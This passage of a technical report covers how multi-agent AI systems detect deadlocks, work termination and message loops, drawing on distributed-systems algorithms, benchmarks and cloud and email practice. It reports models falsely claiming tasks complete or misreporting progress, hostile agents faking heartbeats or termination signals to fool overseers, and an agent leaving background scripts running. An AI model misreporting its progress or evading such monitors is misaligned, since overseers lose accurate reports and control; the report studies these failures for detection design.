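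Agents can also combine the two kinds of wait. A publishing agent may need the finished text and approval from either of two editors. A cycle doesn't prove deadlock here, because one of the editors may be free. Deadlock can also occur without a knot, because the text may never come even if an editor is free to approve. Barbosa and Benevides identified a structure, which they called a b-knot, that is present in such mixed cases exactly when there is deadlock. Besides the arrows, a detector's record must therefore show whether each agent needs all the replies or just one.

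### Cycles that never existed

A detector can find a cycle in its records even though the agents were never in one. Suppose a central observer collects reports from two runtimes. The writer asks the reviewer a question and waits, and the observer receives a report of this. The reviewer answers and the writer resumes, but the report that the wait has ended is delayed. The reviewer then asks the writer for a missing page and waits, and the report of this second wait arrives at once. The observer's records now contain an arrow in each direction, and these form a cycle, although the first wait ended before the second began.

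Knapp calls such an error, which comes from message delays and outdated graphs, a phantom deadlock. A detector that acted on it would stop a healthy agent. *Lecture #9*, a set of university course notes, describes the same fault in Obermarck's algorithm, in which sites share the chains of waits they know about and join them. Because the sites record their chains at different times, the joined chain can contain a cycle that never existed.

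A consistent snapshot would prevent the error, but probes prevent it without one, because each runtime checks the wait against its own current records. In the example, the reviewer's runtime sends its probe after the reviewer's answer. If messages arrive in the order they were sent, the writer receives the answer first and is back at work when the probe comes, so its runtime discards the probe. Chandy and Misra's *A Distributed Algorithm for Detecting Resource Deadlocks in Distributed Systems* proves that this method finds all true deadlocks and reports no false ones, assuming only that messages arrive correctly and in order. Agent systems can easily break the ordering assumption. If answers travel through a chat service and probes through a faster channel, a probe can overtake the answer that should have cancelled it.

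A central observer can also avoid false alarms by giving each wait its own number and asking the agents twice what they are waiting for. If all the waits in a cycle have the same numbers in both rounds, they all existed at the moment between the rounds. The observer must still check that no reply that would end one of the waits is already on its way.

Knapp adds that if members can abandon their work spontaneously, no method can guarantee to report only genuine deadlocks. A detector may find a real cycle that disappears a moment later because one member gave up. This limit matters more for agents than for databases, because language-model agents can give up at any turn, and *DPBench* includes an action for doing so.

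### What the benchmark counts as a deadlock

*DPBench* records a deadlock at the end of any step in which all forks are taken and no agent holds two. The wait-for graph may well contain a cycle at that moment, but any agent can put its fork down on the next turn, which would free a neighbour to eat. The state therefore does not meet the classical definition of deadlock, which requires that nobody in the group can proceed without outside help.

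Among five random players, such a standstill usually breaks up after one step. Each player chooses evenly among at most four legal actions, so one that holds a single fork puts it down with a probability of at least one in four. The chance that none of the five does so on the next step is therefore at most 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%.

The meal counts also suggest that groups often kept eating after a recorded deadlock, or that the deadlock came late. In simultaneous mode, groups of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 averaged 0.446, 0.455 and 0.437 meals per step, even though 25%, 55% and 70% of their runs counted as deadlocks. The benchmark divides total meals by the 30 steps of a full run, so a group that froze early and stayed frozen would have averaged far less.

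The benchmark also counts a run as a deadlock if it reaches the time limit before every agent has eaten a target number of meals. The published figures do not fit this rule. If all five agents had eaten even once within 30 steps, the group would have averaged at least 0.167 meals per step. The random group in sequential mode averaged only 0.048, yet its deadlock rate is 0%. An appendix instead describes a deadlock as no progress for an entire run.

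That appendix also explains Claude's 60% in sequential mode. In the runs that counted as deadlocks, Claude waited in about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini in runs without deadlock. The runs that reached the time limit consisted almost entirely of waiting and failed attempts to take a fork. No agent put a fork down or ever held two. *DPBench* distinguishes these standoffs from a true circular wait but counts them in the same total.

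A wait-for graph could miss such a standoff. An agent that chooses to wait while the fork it needs is free is not waiting for another agent, so no arrow leads from it and the cycle has a gap. A limit on steps without a meal would catch both the standoff and the circular wait, but would not show which had occurred. The difference matters because a polite standoff may need only an instruction to go ahead, while in a circular wait an agent has to give up a fork.

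These problems mostly affect the absolute rates. Gemini's rate of recorded standstills fell from 90% to zero under the same broad definition, so the comparison still shows that three rounds of messages and the ordering rule helped.

### Recording waits that agents express in prose

In the fork example, the program records who holds each fork. An agent that writes "I'll continue once the numbers are confirmed" leaves no such record. The runtime can detect that the agent is idle, because it has ended its turn and no tool call is running, but not whom the agent is waiting for, or whether it is waiting for anyone.

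For any of the algorithms above to work, the runtime needs these facts about each wait:

- which agent is waiting, and for which others;
- whether it needs all of their replies, any one, or some combination;
- what event would end the wait, such as a finished draft;
- when the wait began and ended, and whether the reply is already in transit.

One solution is to make agents declare what they are waiting for. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of characters in two video games. A language model writes a plan for each character, and ordinary software carries it out. In earlier systems, a plan might include instructions such as "attack after your teammate arrives", which the software could not reliably check. *SyncPlan* replaces these with two commands. One makes a character wait until another has started or finished a named step, and the other makes it wait for a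 condition in the game, such as an opponent's health falling below a set value. Each active wait for a teammate adds an arrow to a graph. If an arrow would close a cycle, the software has the model write a new plan.

With such commands, the writer from the start of this report would declare that it is waiting for the reviewer's full review, and the reviewer would declare that it is waiting for the writer's full draft. The second declaration would complete the cycle, and the runtime could report it immediately.

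Unlike *DPBench*, *SyncPlan* separates deadlock from other failures. It does not count a game condition that never comes true, or a run that exceeds its time limit, as a cycle, and other parts of the system handle these cases. But its commands can join conditions with "or", while the detector as described looks only for cycles. If a character is waiting either for a teammate or for an opponent to weaken, a cycle through that teammate could raise a false alarm, because the opponent may weaken at any moment and end the wait. A false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary new plan. You and colleagues never switch off the deadlock check alone in their experiments, so the results do not show how much it contributes.

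When agents do not declare their waits, a detector has to infer them. *STCLocker* (2025), a method for testing self-driving cars, can observe the cars' paths and speeds but has to estimate their intentions. It adds an arrow from one car to another if the first has stopped and its estimated intention involves the second. A similar detector for agents might infer a wait from an agent's silence and the content of its last message. The message would be unreliable evidence, however. When Gemini agents in *DPBench* had three rounds of discussion and announced what they would do next, they did it only 76.2% of the time.

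Declarations can be wrong too. An agent may declare a wait it doesn't need or stop without declaring one, and a hostile agent can lie. So the runtime should use its own records of locks, calls and deliveries wherever it can, and rely on agents' declarations only for the rest.

### Rules under which no cycle can form

The runtime doesn't need to detect cycles if the rules of communication make them impossible, as the ordering rule for forks does. *CoAgent* applies the same idea, without locks, to agents that share files or services. The runtime gives each agent a rank before that agent starts. When a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked one has read, the runtime notifies the higher-ranked agent, which corrects the affected part of its plan. These notices travel only from lower to higher ranks, so they cannot form a cycle. Under this scheme, the repair and the trial copy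 that had deadlocked under locking took 32.8 seconds together.

The ranks are needed to prevent livelock. Lyu and colleagues also considered a version without them, in which every agent is notified of every relevant change. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and another must set *y* to half of *x*. There are no locks, so the agents don't deadlock, but each change sends the other agent back to work and the two never finish.

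Agents follow a different rule in SPELL, a programming language in which a model writes the program that controls its own next steps. An agent may send a message and sleep until the answer comes, but the message always wakes the recipient, and an agent that wakes up drops every wait it had. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) argues that SPELL agents can therefore never wait for each other in a circle.

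The argument uses a wait-for graph. Suppose Alice asks Bob something and goes to sleep, which adds an arrow from Alice to Bob. This arrow could complete a cycle only if another arrow led out of Bob, and none does, because Alice's message has just woken him and removed his waits. The only other way to reach a standstill would be for Bob to finish and fall asleep while Alice still waits for him. The rules prevent this, because an agent that finishes deletes all the arrows pointing to it, and any agent left with no one to wait for wakes up. The arrows from any sleeping agent that waits for an answer therefore lead eventually to an agent that is awake.

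The proof covers only messages between agents. O'Connor notes that SPELL's background computations can still wait for each other forever. The rules come from an early version of the language, and a later version revised them. They have had little practical use. On two coding benchmarks, the agents rarely delegated work and never did so successfully. In separate games that required agents to run side by side, GPT-5.4 completed 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol completed 22.

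Waking up also doesn't guarantee that an agent has an answer. If Alice and Bob ask each other for something at the same moment, both messages arrive and both agents wake, but neither has what it needed. Sensible agents would now answer each other, but each could instead repeat its question, and the same thing would happen again. They would never be deadlocked, but they could repeat this exchange indefinitely, using compute each time.

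## An orchestrator and its sub-agents: knowing when all the work has ended

Deadlock detection establishes whether some agents are stuck, but an orchestrator more often has to decide whether all of them have finished. If it concludes too early that they have, it delivers a report with a piece missing or shuts down an agent in the middle of a task. If it never reaches that conclusion, the user keeps waiting for work that may already be complete.

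Suppose an orchestrator producing a market report gives one chapter each to three sub-agents, A, B and C. B splits its chapter between two new agents, D and E. A, C and D finish and send in their results. E, the only agent still at work, finds it needs a figure from A, so it sends A a question and ends its turn. A wakes up, answers and goes idle again. E then completes its half and sends it to B, B sends the whole chapter to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator finishes the report.

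The team exchanges twelve work messages: five tasks, five results, one question and one answer. An agent that has ended its turn counts as idle here even if it expects a reply. Just after E sends its question, it is hard to tell whether the work has ended. All six agents are idle, but the work continues because the question is still on its way.

### Asking each agent whether it is idle

An overseer that asks each agent in turn whether it is idle can wrongly conclude that the work has ended. Suppose it asks A first, and A has finished and is idle. While the overseer moves on to B, E sends its question to A and ends its turn. The overseer then finds B, C, D and E idle and concludes that the work has ended, but A is now looking up the figure. *Termination Detection* (Pai, 2018), a set of course slides, describes the same problem. Asking all the agents at the same instant would not help either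 if the question were still in transit.

If the overseer sends its question to an agent's ordinary inbox, the message wakes the agent, and the language model has to produce an answer. The overseer should therefore query the runtime instead.

If a single runtime starts every agent and delivers every message, it can use one counter to detect when all the work has ended. The runtime adds one for each message, including the user's request, and subtracts one when the recipient finishes the turn that handled it. Any messages the recipient sent during that turn have already been counted, so the counter reaches zero only when no agent is working and no message is in transit. The three algorithms below are for teams whose agents run under separate runtimes, none of which can keep this count alone.

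### A tree of unanswered messages

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, consider work that starts with one message from outside and spreads from there, as a user's request does. The recipient of each work message must eventually return one signal, a control message used only for detection. Each runtime counts the work messages its agent has received but not yet answered with a signal, and the signals its agent has yet to receive for messages it sent.

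The method depends on the order of the signals. When a message brings an agent into the work, the agent's runtime delays the signal for that message until the agent is idle and no signals are owed to it. The runtime can send the signals for all other messages immediately. Until it sends the delayed signal, the agent is a child of the message's sender in a tree with the orchestrator at the root.

In the market-report team, the orchestrator is owed three signals after it hands out the chapters, and B is owed two. When A sends its result, the orchestrator's runtime returns a signal immediately. A is now idle and owed nothing, so its runtime sends the signal for the original task, and A leaves the tree. C and D leave in the same way.

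While E's question to A is in transit, every agent is idle. However, E is still waiting for a signal from A, B for one from E, and the orchestrator for one from B, so the orchestrator cannot announce that the work has ended. When the question arrives, A rejoins the tree, this time below E. A answers and leaves the tree, followed by E and then B. Once the orchestrator has finished the report and is waiting for no more signals, it announces that the work has ended. By then, the twelve work messages have produced twelve signals.

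Dijkstra and Scholten prove that, under its assumptions, the method never announces the end too early and never misses it. An agent can leave the tree only when there are no agents below it, so no agent is still at work when the orchestrator leaves. Once the work has ended, the remaining signals always reach the orchestrator.

### Fractions that add up to one

Huang (1989), in *Detecting Termination of Distributed Computations by External Agents*, replaces the tree with a total weight of 1, which the orchestrator holds at the start. Each work message carries part of the sender's weight, and the recipient adds that part to its own. A sub-agent that becomes idle returns all its weight to the orchestrator in a control message. The work has ended when the orchestrator is idle and its weight is 1 again.

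If every sender puts half its weight into each message, the weights develop as follows.

| Where the weight is | After all five tasks have arrived | Just after E sends its question |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1/8 | 31/32 |
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/16 | 0 |
| C | 1/8 | 0 |
| D | 1/8 | 0 |
| E | 1/16 | 0 |
| Question in transit | none | 1/32 |

The last column assumes that all returned weight has arrived. The missing 1/32 travels with the question, so the orchestrator knows that something is still outstanding, but not what, because it may not know that E exists.

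This run takes nine control messages. B returns weight three times, because it goes idle after handing out its two tasks and again after each result. A and E each return weight twice, and C and D each return it once. The three results sent straight to the orchestrator need no control message, because they carry weight back themselves.

The fractions need exact arithmetic, because the number format most programs use for decimals starts to round after about fifty halvings. The total can then reach 1 while a tiny share is still outstanding, and the orchestrator announces too early that the work has ended. A runtime can avoid this by storing each weight as a whole-number numerator and denominator.

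### Markers and recorded connections

The snapshot algorithm by Chandy and Lamport produces the consistent picture of the whole system described at the start of this report. It uses markers, control messages that separate what an agent sent before its state was on record from what it sent afterwards. The runtimes follow three rules:

- The runtime that starts the snapshot records its own agent's state and sends a marker on every outgoing connection before any further work message.
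- A runtime that receives its first marker records its agent's state, notes that the connection the marker came through is empty, and sends markers on all its own outgoing connections.
- On each of its other incoming connections, a runtime notes the work messages that arrive between its own recording and the marker on that connection. These messages were in transit.

Suppose the orchestrator's runtime starts a snapshot at the hard moment, while E's question is still on its way to A. A's runtime receives a marker, records A as idle and starts watching the connection from E. E's runtime receives its first marker from A or B, records E as idle and sends a marker to A. Messages on a connection arrive in the order they were sent, so E's question reaches A before E's marker, and A's runtime records the question as undelivered. The finished snapshot contains six idle agents and one undelivered message,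 so the orchestrator cannot announce that the work has ended.

Six pairs of agents exchange messages in this team, so each snapshot needs twelve markers, one for each one-way connection. Chandy and Lamport treat collecting the recorded pieces as a separate step. If each of the other five runtimes sends its piece straight to the orchestrator's, that adds five messages, for a total of 17 control messages per snapshot. The orchestrator must repeat the snapshot until one shows that the work has ended. One snapshot a minute during a twenty-minute job would take 340 control messages.

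| Method | Control messages in this run | When it can start | Do messages have to arrive in order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of unanswered messages | 12 | With the first message | No |
| Splitting the weight | 9 | With the first message | No |
| Snapshot | 17 per snapshot | At any time | Yes |

An overseer that becomes suspicious of a team already running needs a detection method that can start late. According to Mittal, Venkatesan and Peri in *Message-Optimal and Latency-Optimal Termination Detection Algorithms for Arbitrary Topologies*, such a method needs at least one control message per connection in the worst case, and it works only if every connection keeps messages in order. They also compare delays. In a tree, the last signals may need as many steps as there are agents to reach the top, whereas returned weight reaches a directly connected orchestrator in one step.

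### When a sub-agent crashes

All three methods assume that no agent crashes and no message disappears. Suppose E's machine fails just after E sends its question and returns its weight.

In the tree, A answers the question, but E never sends B its signal, so B never sends its own and the orchestrator waits forever. With Huang's method, A attaches half of its 1/32 to an answer that nobody receives and returns the other half, which leaves the orchestrator at 63/64. The snapshot stays incomplete because E's runtime neither records a state nor passes on markers.

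This failure is at least safe, because the orchestrator receives no announcement instead of a false one. A careless repair can make it unsafe. If B crashes while E is still writing, an operator might send B's missing signal to release the orchestrator, which would then announce the end while E is still working. A correct repair needs a record of everything B had started. Researchers have designed fault-tolerant versions. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Termination Detection by Weight-throwing Protocol* (Hasrat, Atif and Naeem, 2018) analyses one that Yu-Chee Tseng published in 1995.

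A crash is itself hard to detect. In *How Processes Learn* (1985), Chandy and Misra show that no process can detect another's failure without time-outs. A failed process sends nothing, so the others can't tell whether it has failed or is just slow. A time-out can distinguish the two only if we can assume limits on how long agents take to work and how long messages take to arrive. That assumption is hard to make for a language-model agent, which may spend seconds or an hour on a step.

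### The least that detection can cost

The same paper, by Chandy and Misra, sets a lower limit on control messages, stating that detecting termination requires "at least as many overhead messages, in general," as the work itself has messages. The proof constructs a run in which this is true but does not claim that it is true of every run, so Mittal and colleagues state the limit as a worst case. Huang's method does not contradict the limit by needing only nine control messages for twelve work messages here.

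Two agents are enough to show why the limit holds. Suppose A and E are both working. If both go idle, the work has ended and no more messages will arrive, so one of them, say A, has to send a control message unprompted. Now suppose A goes idle while E is still working. A cannot tell whether E is idle, so it sends the control message anyway. E then sends A a new piece of work, both are busy again, and the same argument applies. Such a run has a separate control message for every work message.

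No cleverer algorithm can avoid this, but the dependable methods come close to the limit. The tree uses exactly one signal per work message.

### Whether cost or access is the real obstacle

Doubling the number of messages adds little to the cost of running agents, because a control message costs far less than a model call. At an illustrative price of two dollars per million tokens, a call that reads 20,000 tokens costs four cents. A signal is a few hundred bytes that ordinary software can handle. If a million signals cost a dollar, one model call costs as much as 40,000 signals, and the twelve signals in the example cost about a thousandth of a cent. If the signals passed through the models instead, the twelve extra calls would cost 48 cents, and the models might answer wrongly.

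Access is the larger obstacle. Suppose E belongs to another company, which runs it on its own machines. The tree method can still detect termination if that company's runtime counts messages and returns signals. The company need not reveal E's instructions, its conversation or even whether E has helpers. If E does have helpers, its last signal arrives later.

But the company's runtime does have to take part, and so does everything that E starts. If the runtime returned the signal as soon as E replied, and a helper was still changing files, the orchestrator would announce the end too early. The method would also have missed the background scripts that Ash left running in the OpenClaw trial, since they neither received work messages nor had signals to return.

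Detecting deadlock or livelock requires more access. The overseer needs the company's record of waits, or even the text its agents wrote, and the company may have good reasons to refuse. The main difficulty in getting global state is therefore persuading several owners to cooperate, which gets harder the more each must disclose.

### What silence and an announcement mean

The proofs by Dijkstra and Scholten cover only computations in which every participant sends a finite number of messages, so they don't cover work that never ends. The orchestrator's records would be identical, with one signal owed by B, whether A and E kept asking each other questions forever, E was doing a long calculation, E had crashed, a signal had gone missing, or E kept starting new agents.

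These algorithms can report that work has ended, but if they haven't, that is not evidence that the work will never end. An overseer needs a limit on time or money, or a measure of progress, to decide when to intervene before the algorithm reports an end.

The orchestrator can announce that all the work has ended when some of it is unfinished. Suppose A reads E's question and ends its turn without answering. A's runtime returns the signal, E is idle and is owed no signals, and the remaining signals are returned up to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then announces the end, although E never wrote its half of the chapter. This meets the definition of termination, but the team is deadlocked. Dijkstra and Scholten noticed the similarity between termination and deadlock, and thought others could probably adapt their method to detect deadlock. After the announcement, the orchestrator still has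 to check whether the results are there.

### Letting the model or the runtime declare the end

Many agent systems skip this accounting and let the model declare the task complete. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) examined 17 widely used agent frameworks in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. In 13, a signal from the model normally ends the run; in three, the runtime decides; and for one, the documentation didn't make clear which applies. The signal may be an agreed phrase, a call to a finishing tool or a reply with no tool call. OpenHands, a runtime for coding agents, records a run as "finished" when the model replies with text and no tool call, even though it also has a status for stuck agents.

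Wang and colleagues extended a customer-service benchmark to test whether models report their progress reliably. The model had to end each message to the simulated customer with a tag for the current stage of the task, and the researchers compared these tags with the benchmark's own records. In the middle of a task, GPT-4.1 named the correct stage in 5.8% of checks and GPT-5.5 in 11.5%. After completion, both were right in almost 90%. The newer GPT-6 Astra, after the researchers removed a wrapper around its replies, was right in every mid-task check but in only 48.1% of checks after completion. Its wrong tags all named an earlier stage, so an orchestrator that relied on them could keep a finished agent running.

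One of their experiments resembles delegation. The models had completed one step of a task but not the second. In one version, the researchers withdrew the tool for the second step and told the model that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have meant that they had nothing left to do. That ambiguity is dangerous for an orchestrator, because B could report "completed" as soon as it had passed its chapter to D and E.

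Wang and colleagues then replayed 336 recorded runs under two rules to measure how the choice of judge affects the outcome. Under the first, the model's output determined when a run ended, and either a completion tag or a missing tag ended it. Under the second, the runtime determined the stage from what had happened in the environment.

| Outcome of 336 replayed runs | Model declares the end | Runtime declares the end |
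|---|---|---|
| Ended correctly | 114 | 164 |
| Ended because a tag was missing | 62 | 0 |
| Ended on a premature claim of completion | 8 | 0 |
| Incomplete for other reasons | 152 | 172 |

The model's rule cut off 70 runs, 50 of which finished correctly under the runtime's rule. Missing tags caused most of the damage. Asking for the tag again might have saved some of those runs, so the replay does not purely compare the model's judgement with the runtime's. The runtime's rule still left about half the runs incomplete, because correctly detecting that work remains does not ensure that the work gets done.

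A further 2,304 live runs support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. The success rate was 40.8% with tags and 53.8% when a reply without a tool call returned control to the user. When the runtime decided whether the work had ended and told the model to continue, the rate was 81.1% if the prompt also allowed the model to fill gaps with default values, and 40.8% if it did not. The wording of the prompt therefore mattered as much as how the end was determined.

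These runs used single agents, and errors add up in a team. In the live runs with tags, 1.6% stopped because the agent claimed too early that it had finished. If five sub-agents each made this mistake independently at that rate, nearly 8% of team runs would contain at least one premature claim.

The drawback of leaving the decision to the runtime is that someone has to write a check for each kind of task. For the market report, the runtime might require all three chapters, including both halves of B's. It can use this check to confirm that the results exist, and the termination algorithm to confirm that no agent is still changing them.

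### Live status reports

Neither check helps while the orchestrator is waiting and receives no messages. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way for agents to report their status during a run. Version 0.1, published in October 2026, is a draft for discussion, and no standards body has adopted it.

Under the proposal, each agent registers with a status server and declares how often it will send a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is still running. If the server receives nothing for two and a half intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable. With a ten-second interval, the server would detect E's crash after 25 seconds. The orchestrator could then replace E, which none of the three algorithms would have prompted it to do.

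The margin allows for one lost heartbeat but not two in a row. If one heartbeat in a hundred went missing at random, a healthy agent with a ten-second interval would trigger a false alarm almost once a day, and the team of six about five times a day. The next heartbeat clears the alarm, so a false alarm does harm only if the orchestrator has already acted on it. Six agents also send 2,160 heartbeats an hour, far more than the number of signals in a termination algorithm, but heartbeats are small and no model has to read them.

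Heartbeats can continue after the work has stopped, so an agent may also send a counter that rises with each completed step. If an agent has a task in progress and its counter does not rise within the time limit it declared at registration, the server marks the agent as stalled. An agent that has delegated its task or is waiting for a person's approval is exempt, so the server does not mark B as stalled while it waits for D and E.

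If A and E each delegate a task to the other, they are in deadlock, but the server raises no alarm because both are exempt. The server also cannot draw a wait-for graph from the standard reports of delegated tasks, because they have no field for the agent that received the task. The test also misses endless activity, because the counter rises with every model call, tool call or message. Two agents that kept thanking each other would appear to be making progress.

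The server's display also can't replace a termination algorithm, because it shows only the latest report from each agent and doesn't record work messages in transit. In the example, all six agents could appear idle while E's question was still on its way to A. An orchestrator that took the display as proof that all work had ended would make the same mistake as the overseer who asked each agent in turn.

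The proposal leaves combining several status servers for later. Each server covers one deployment, so if E runs at another company, the orchestrator's server may have no information about it. However, Gosmar and colleagues keep prompts and outputs out of the reports, which should make the reports easier for owners to share.

They also acknowledge that a compromised agent can send correct-looking heartbeats indefinitely. Their draft therefore lets other components report on an agent, and the server displays a caller's report of repeated time-outs next to the agent's own report that it is healthy. The termination algorithms don't use reports from other components, so a hostile E could withhold its signal and keep the orchestrator waiting forever, or send it early and continue to work after the orchestrator had announced the end.

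## Cloud functions and automatic e-mail: counting how often a message has been passed on

A hop count can catch a loop that passes work from one agent to the next. Each message carries a number that records how many times the work has changed hands, and any machine that receives a message with too high a count can refuse it. This can be much simpler than detecting a deadlock or the end of a job, which requires an overseer to combine records from several agents. Internet routers and mail servers have used hop counts for decades, and Amazon applies the same method to the small programs that customers run in its cloud.

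### How Amazon stops a function that triggers itself

AWS Lambda is Amazon's service for running short programs, called functions, in response to events such as a message arriving in a queue. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, by Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, gives the example of a system that processes orders. A function takes each new order from one queue, updates it and should put the result in a second queue, but a wrong setting makes it put the result back in the first. This triggers the function again, so it keeps processing the same order.

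Lambda breaks the loop by using a count in the event's trace header, a line of metadata that travels with the event. In a header entry such as "43e12f0f:5", the first part identifies a function and the second is the number of times this event has triggered it. When the function sends the event on, Amazon's software library adds one to the number. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, Lambda blocks the next run after about 16 in the same chain. The queue may deliver the message again, but Lambda keeps blocking it until the queue stops retrying and moves the message to a separate queue for failures, if the owner has set one up.

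The detection is free and on by default, and since August 2026 it has covered all of Amazon's commercial regions (AWS, 2026). But it works only where the software passes the count along. Amazon's message queues, notification service, file storage, custom event buses and direct calls between functions all do this, provided the function uses a recent enough version of the library. If the loop runs through Amazon's database DynamoDB, Lambda can't detect it. AWS therefore advises customers to set separate alarms on spending and on unusual numbers of runs.

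Lambda stops each chain but does not fix the underlying fault, so every new order starts another chain of 16 runs. The warning e-mail can take up to three and a half hours. At 1,000 orders an hour, 3,500 orders would by then have caused 56,000 runs, and none of the orders would have reached the second queue. Lambda also immediately updates a counter of refused runs, which can give an earlier warning if someone has set an alarm on it.

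Lambda can also stop messages that aren't looping. When a function takes several messages at once, Lambda uses the highest count among them and rejects the whole batch if that count is over the limit. A new order that shares a batch with a looping one fails with it, at least on that attempt.

Some functions call themselves on purpose, for instance to work through a long list in portions. *Recursive Loop error stopping lambda execution*, a question on Amazon's support forum, describes an intended loop that stopped at the 16th round. Owners can now permit such loops for a single function, through Amazon's web console, a command or a programming interface. Ngai and Murari, in *AWS Lambda introduces recursive loop detection APIs*, explain that this avoids disrupting deliberate designs as the detection expands to more services. The setting offers only "Allow" and "Terminate", so the owner of a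 job that needs 40 rounds can't raise the limit to 50. Choosing "Allow" also switches off the counter of refused runs, so if the job later goes wrong and runs 5,000 rounds, the owner will learn of it only from other alarms.

### One mail loop, step by step

The Internet Protocol uses the same idea. DARPA's 1981 standard gave every data packet a "time to live". The sender sets it, each machine along the route reduces it, and a machine that finds it at zero destroys the packet. The field was originally measured in seconds, but every router must subtract at least one, however fast it works, so the field effectively limits hops, as Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live (TTL)* explains. Its eight bits allow at most 255 hops.

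In e-mail, the count goes up instead of down. Each server that accepts a message adds a "Received" line to it, and later servers can count these lines. IETF's *SMTP* (2025), the internet standards body's revision of the mail standard, calls this method "effective, although rarely optimal" and recommends a limit of at least 100 lines.

Suppose Ana forwards her office mail to her private address, forgetting that she once set the private address to forward to the office. If we ignore any lines from the sender's own server, this happens:

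1. A colleague writes to Ana's office address. The office server adds the first line and forwards the message.
2. The private server adds the second line and sends the message back to the office.
3. The two servers continue in this way, adding two lines per round.
4. After 50 rounds, the message reaches the office server with 100 lines, and the server refuses it.
5. The private server had accepted the message, so it must report the failure. It sends the colleague a notice with an empty return address.
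6. If the notice can't reach the colleague either, no server may send a notice about the notice, which prevents a second loop.

Neither server had access to the other's forwarding rule. The message carried a record of how often it had been passed on, so one server could detect the loop alone, without a snapshot or any control messages. The count adds only a few bytes to each message.

However, this method works only when messages keep being passed on. In a deadlock, messages stop before their counts get high. A single agent that repeats the same tool call passes nothing on, so it needs a limit on its turns instead.

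The right limit depends on how long legitimate chains get. SparkPost's *mail loop* documents a default of 20 lines for its mail server. The server chasquid refuses mail after 50, though a comment in its code calls the check "not infallible". LevelBlue's *Change the Hop Count limit* gives a default of 25 and describes longer legitimate routes as extremely rare. Each server applies its own limit, so the strictest one on the route determines whether a message arrives.

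A high count also shows only that a message has been passed on many times, and the message may no longer be looping. Youngman (2007), in *More intelligent mail loop detection*, describes messages that had looped inside another organisation's server and then escaped. They arrived with so many "Received" lines that Youngman's server rejected them, although the loop was over. Youngman suggested checking whether the server had received the same message before. An agent system could similarly reject a task that went back and forth fifteen times, even though someone had since resolved it.

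### When every reply is a new message

Counting lines fails when two automatic responders answer each other. If Ana and Ben are both on holiday, each absence notice is a new message with none of the lines from the one that prompted it. The count starts again with every reply and never gets near 100.

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) recommends labelling automatic messages with an "Auto-Submitted" header. Its value is "auto-replied" for an automatic answer and "auto-generated" for a message from a source such as a scheduled program. Messages written by people normally lack this header, though they can carry it with the value "no". A responder should not answer any message labelled as automatic. Moore also recommends sending absence notices to the same sender no more than once in seven days.

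One careful responder is enough to stop a loop between two. Suppose Ana writes to Ben just before she leaves. Ben's responder sends a labelled notice, Ana's responder recognises the label, and the exchange ends after one automatic message. If Ben's responder is old and follows neither rule, Ana's responder answers its unlabelled notice, and Ben's responder answers that. Ana's responder has already written to Ben this week, so it stays silent, and the exchange ends after three automatic messages.

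A worse case is what Moore calls "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message triggers several others and each of those does the same. Moore therefore recommends sending an automatic response to only one address. A hop limit gives weak protection here because it restricts the length of each chain but not the number of chains. If the faulty order function put two messages back into the queue instead of one, a limit of 16 rounds would still allow 65,535 runs from a single order.

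Agents can't adopt the "Auto-Submitted" rule as it stands, because most of the messages they are supposed to answer are automatic. The label would still help a runtime count the messages sent since a person last wrote, which an overseer of Ash and Flux would have needed to do. Moore similarly allows responders to request replies from other programs, provided they prevent loops by some other means.

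### A question that rightly comes back

A message can also carry a list of the agents it has visited. The simplest rule is to refuse any message that returns to an agent on the list, which catches a loop after one round instead of after 16 or 100 hops. But agents sometimes have good reason to consult the same agent twice.

Suppose three agents organise a dinner. A deals with the customer and asks B to plan the evening. B asks C for caterers' prices. C needs the number of guests, which only A knows, so C asks A. The path is A, B, C, A, and the hop count is only three. A visited list would block C's question, even though a one-word answer from A would let all three finish.

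Suppose A doesn't know the number either and asks B to find out. B asks C, and C asks A again. This is a real loop, but C's first question reaches A by the same path as in the healthy consultation. The table compares three possible rules.

| What happens | At most 16 hops | No agent twice | No agent more than three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| C asks A once and gets an answer | Allowed | Refused at hop 3 | Allowed |
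| The question keeps circling | Refused at hop 17 | Refused at hop 3 | Refused at hop 9 |
| A useful chain runs through 20 different agents | Refused at hop 17 | Allowed | Allowed |
| An endless chain keeps adding new agents | Refused at hop 17 | Missed | Missed |

Counting visits to each agent seems the best compromise, as long as there is also a limit on total hops. Lambda's method is close to this. Its header carries a count for a single function, so by Amazon's description a chain through twenty different functions should not trigger loop detection.

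A stricter runtime could record each question with the agent that received it, and refuse a question only if the same agent has already received it. That would allow C's first question and stop the second at hop six. But C may word the question differently the second time, and the runtime would then have to determine whether the two versions mean the same thing.

C's question can also cause a deadlock. If A can't respond to anything until B replies, all three agents wait for each other forever and the hop count stays at three. This could happen under Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different makers communicate. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a call that hands over a task waits by default until the task ends or needs more input. The dinner can go ahead only if A's runtime accepts new questions while A waits.

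### Depth ceilings and reply caps

When agents create other agents, the natural count is depth, the number of delegations between an agent and the start of the chain. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security protocol that checks this depth. Each agent has a signed identity, and a trusted program called the kernel holds the agent's private key. To create a child agent, a parent must ask the kernel, which checks the child's depth against a ceiling. The request can include a lower ceiling but cannot raise the kernel's own, because the smaller of the two applies.

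Since the kernel keeps the record, an agent can't reset its depth by rewording the task. The kernel also records which parent created which child, and revoking a parent's identity revokes those of all its descendants, which would be a quick way to stop a runaway group of agents. The software that verifies these chains has its own visited list and hop limit, so it can't get stuck following a circular chain. *InterSAGE* presents a design without measurements, so it offers no evidence about which ceiling would suit real work.

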